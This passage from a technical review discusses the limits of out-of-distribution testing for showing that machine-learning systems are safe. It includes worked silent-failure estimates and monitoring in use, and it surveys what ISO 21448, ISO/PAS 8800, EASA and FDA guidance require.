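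The review also notes that researchers seldom treat OOD inputs as draws from a distribution, and usually call any input OOD if it differs enough from the training data. This undermines the statistical bound, which needs a defined population. A random sample of blurred scans can support a claim about scans with that kind of blur, but not about OOD inputs in general, because nobody can randomly sample everything that might go wrong.

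The gap can matter a great deal. Let $r$ be the silent-failure rate that the developer calculated from the tests and $u$ the share of inputs in use that belong to kinds no test set represented. In the worst case, all of these inputs are silent failures, and the true rate is

$$(1-u)\,r + u .$$

With $r = 3.3\%$ and $u = 2\%$, the rate could be as high as 5.2%, but the developer can't get a value for $u$ from the tests. Sinha and colleagues call provable safety guarantees "virtually unattainable" for robots in open environments, because designers generally cannot identify everything around a robot that affects its learned components.

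### Replies to the objection

Developers can respond by restricting the claim to a stated operating domain, meaning the conditions in which they permit the system to run. For aircraft, Torens and Gupta (2025) list limits on altitude, lighting, weather and location, and give the example of flying only between 10 am and 2 pm. A clock or an altimeter can check limits like these without relying on the model's own uncertainty. Henriksson and colleagues suggest that developers also exclude a kind of scene from the domain if the test results on it are poor, better training doesn't fix them and the uncertainty estimate doesn't flag them.

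Stating the domain makes $u$ smaller but not zero, because someone can always think of another condition to add, as Valentin argued about runway approaches.

Another reply is to test several kinds of shift. An estimate that does well on a new scanner, an older group of patients and a rare disease is more likely to do well on a fourth shift than one tested only on blur. But the developer chose these shifts, so they are not a random sample. Even if they were random, five successes out of five would leave an upper bound of 45% on the share of shifts on which the estimate fails. Knowing why a method works can add more support than the count alone. A decision tree repeats its last value outside the training range, so a developer can expect it to fail on many extrapolations without testing each one. Tambon and colleagues hope that a better understanding of what is out of distribution for a given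 model could eventually lead to formal guarantees.

Monitoring the system in use can detect changes that the tests left out. In the hospital example, the estimate flags 6.8% of expected scans and 50% of unexpected ones. If $F$ is the share flagged in use, then

$$p \approx \frac{F - 0.068}{0.50 - 0.068} .$$

A flag rate of 11% suggests that about 10% of scans are unexpected, and a rise to 20% suggests about 30%. This assumes that the unexpected scans resemble those in the test. A new kind of scan that gets a low uncertainty estimate would not raise the flag rate, so the hospital also needs to check some unflagged diagnoses. If doctors examine 300 randomly chosen unflagged diagnoses from one month and find no errors, probably less than about 1% of that month's unflagged diagnoses are wrong.

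This sample comes from the inputs the system actually receives, including any kinds that nobody thought to test, so it answers the objection more directly than another OOD test set would. But the result applies only to that month, and the sample may not include very rare kinds of scan. By the time the sample is checked, errors may also have harmed patients, unless doctors made the decisions themselves during a trial period.

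Sinha and colleagues would judge the whole system rather than the model alone. If a delivery drone's camera network fails to detect a pedestrian, the drone needs safeguards that keep the mistake from causing an accident. The researchers propose monitors that use information from all the drone's sensors and components to predict poor performance before a failure occurs. One network's silent failure may then do no harm, but the developer has to show that the other components don't fail under the same conditions, such as fog that could affect two cameras at once.

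### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that can occur even when no part has malfunctioned. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), its main requirement is that developers show, with evidence from verification and validation, that the remaining risk is below an acceptable level. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are safe. An unforeseen input that causes a silent failure is an unknown, unsafe scenario, and an OOD test can make some of these known. The standard requires evidence about risk rather than a particular uncertainty test, and Tambon and colleagues found that an earlier edition gave no strict criteria for OOD inputs or uncertainty.

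A newer specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, was published in 2024 as *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. Its final draft has clauses on safety requirements for managing uncertainty, on defining the input space and on designing thresholds. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) says the specification's safety life cycle also includes checking the coverage of test data and monitoring the AI in operation. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* describes the specification as strictly non-prescriptive about how developers meet its objectives. A comparison of uncertainty on ID and OOD data could therefore serve as evidence without being the prescribed test. ISO documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

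A developer who follows the specification still needs a maximum silent-failure rate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already translated the whole vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component. It argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions and hand control back to the driver in others. Henriksson and colleagues had to assume their limits of 15% and 50% for the same purpose.

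In aviation, regulators are still preparing binding rules for machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued guidance since 2021, and its *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* presented the objectives as "possible expectations". Researchers often describe the guidance in stronger terms. According to Stefani et al. (2026), it mandates that applicants show complete coverage of the operating domain, and Torens and Gupta list supervision of the environmental conditions during operation as mandatory. EASA proposed its first detailed specifications in November 2025. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

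EASA (2026), in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, suggests asking applicants whether their validation evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions" and how they will detect data drift after deployment. These questions are for early discussions and include no minimum number of test inputs or limit on missed errors. A developer may also have included the same edge cases in the training data, so covering them does not necessarily test the system outside its training conditions. An authority that wants evidence about unexpected inputs would have to ask which conditions the developer kept out of training.

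The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance documents for medical devices, including devices that use AI, are recommendations. A manufacturer may follow another approach if it satisfies the underlying law, so any advice in the guidance to test on data from new sites is not in itself a legal requirement.
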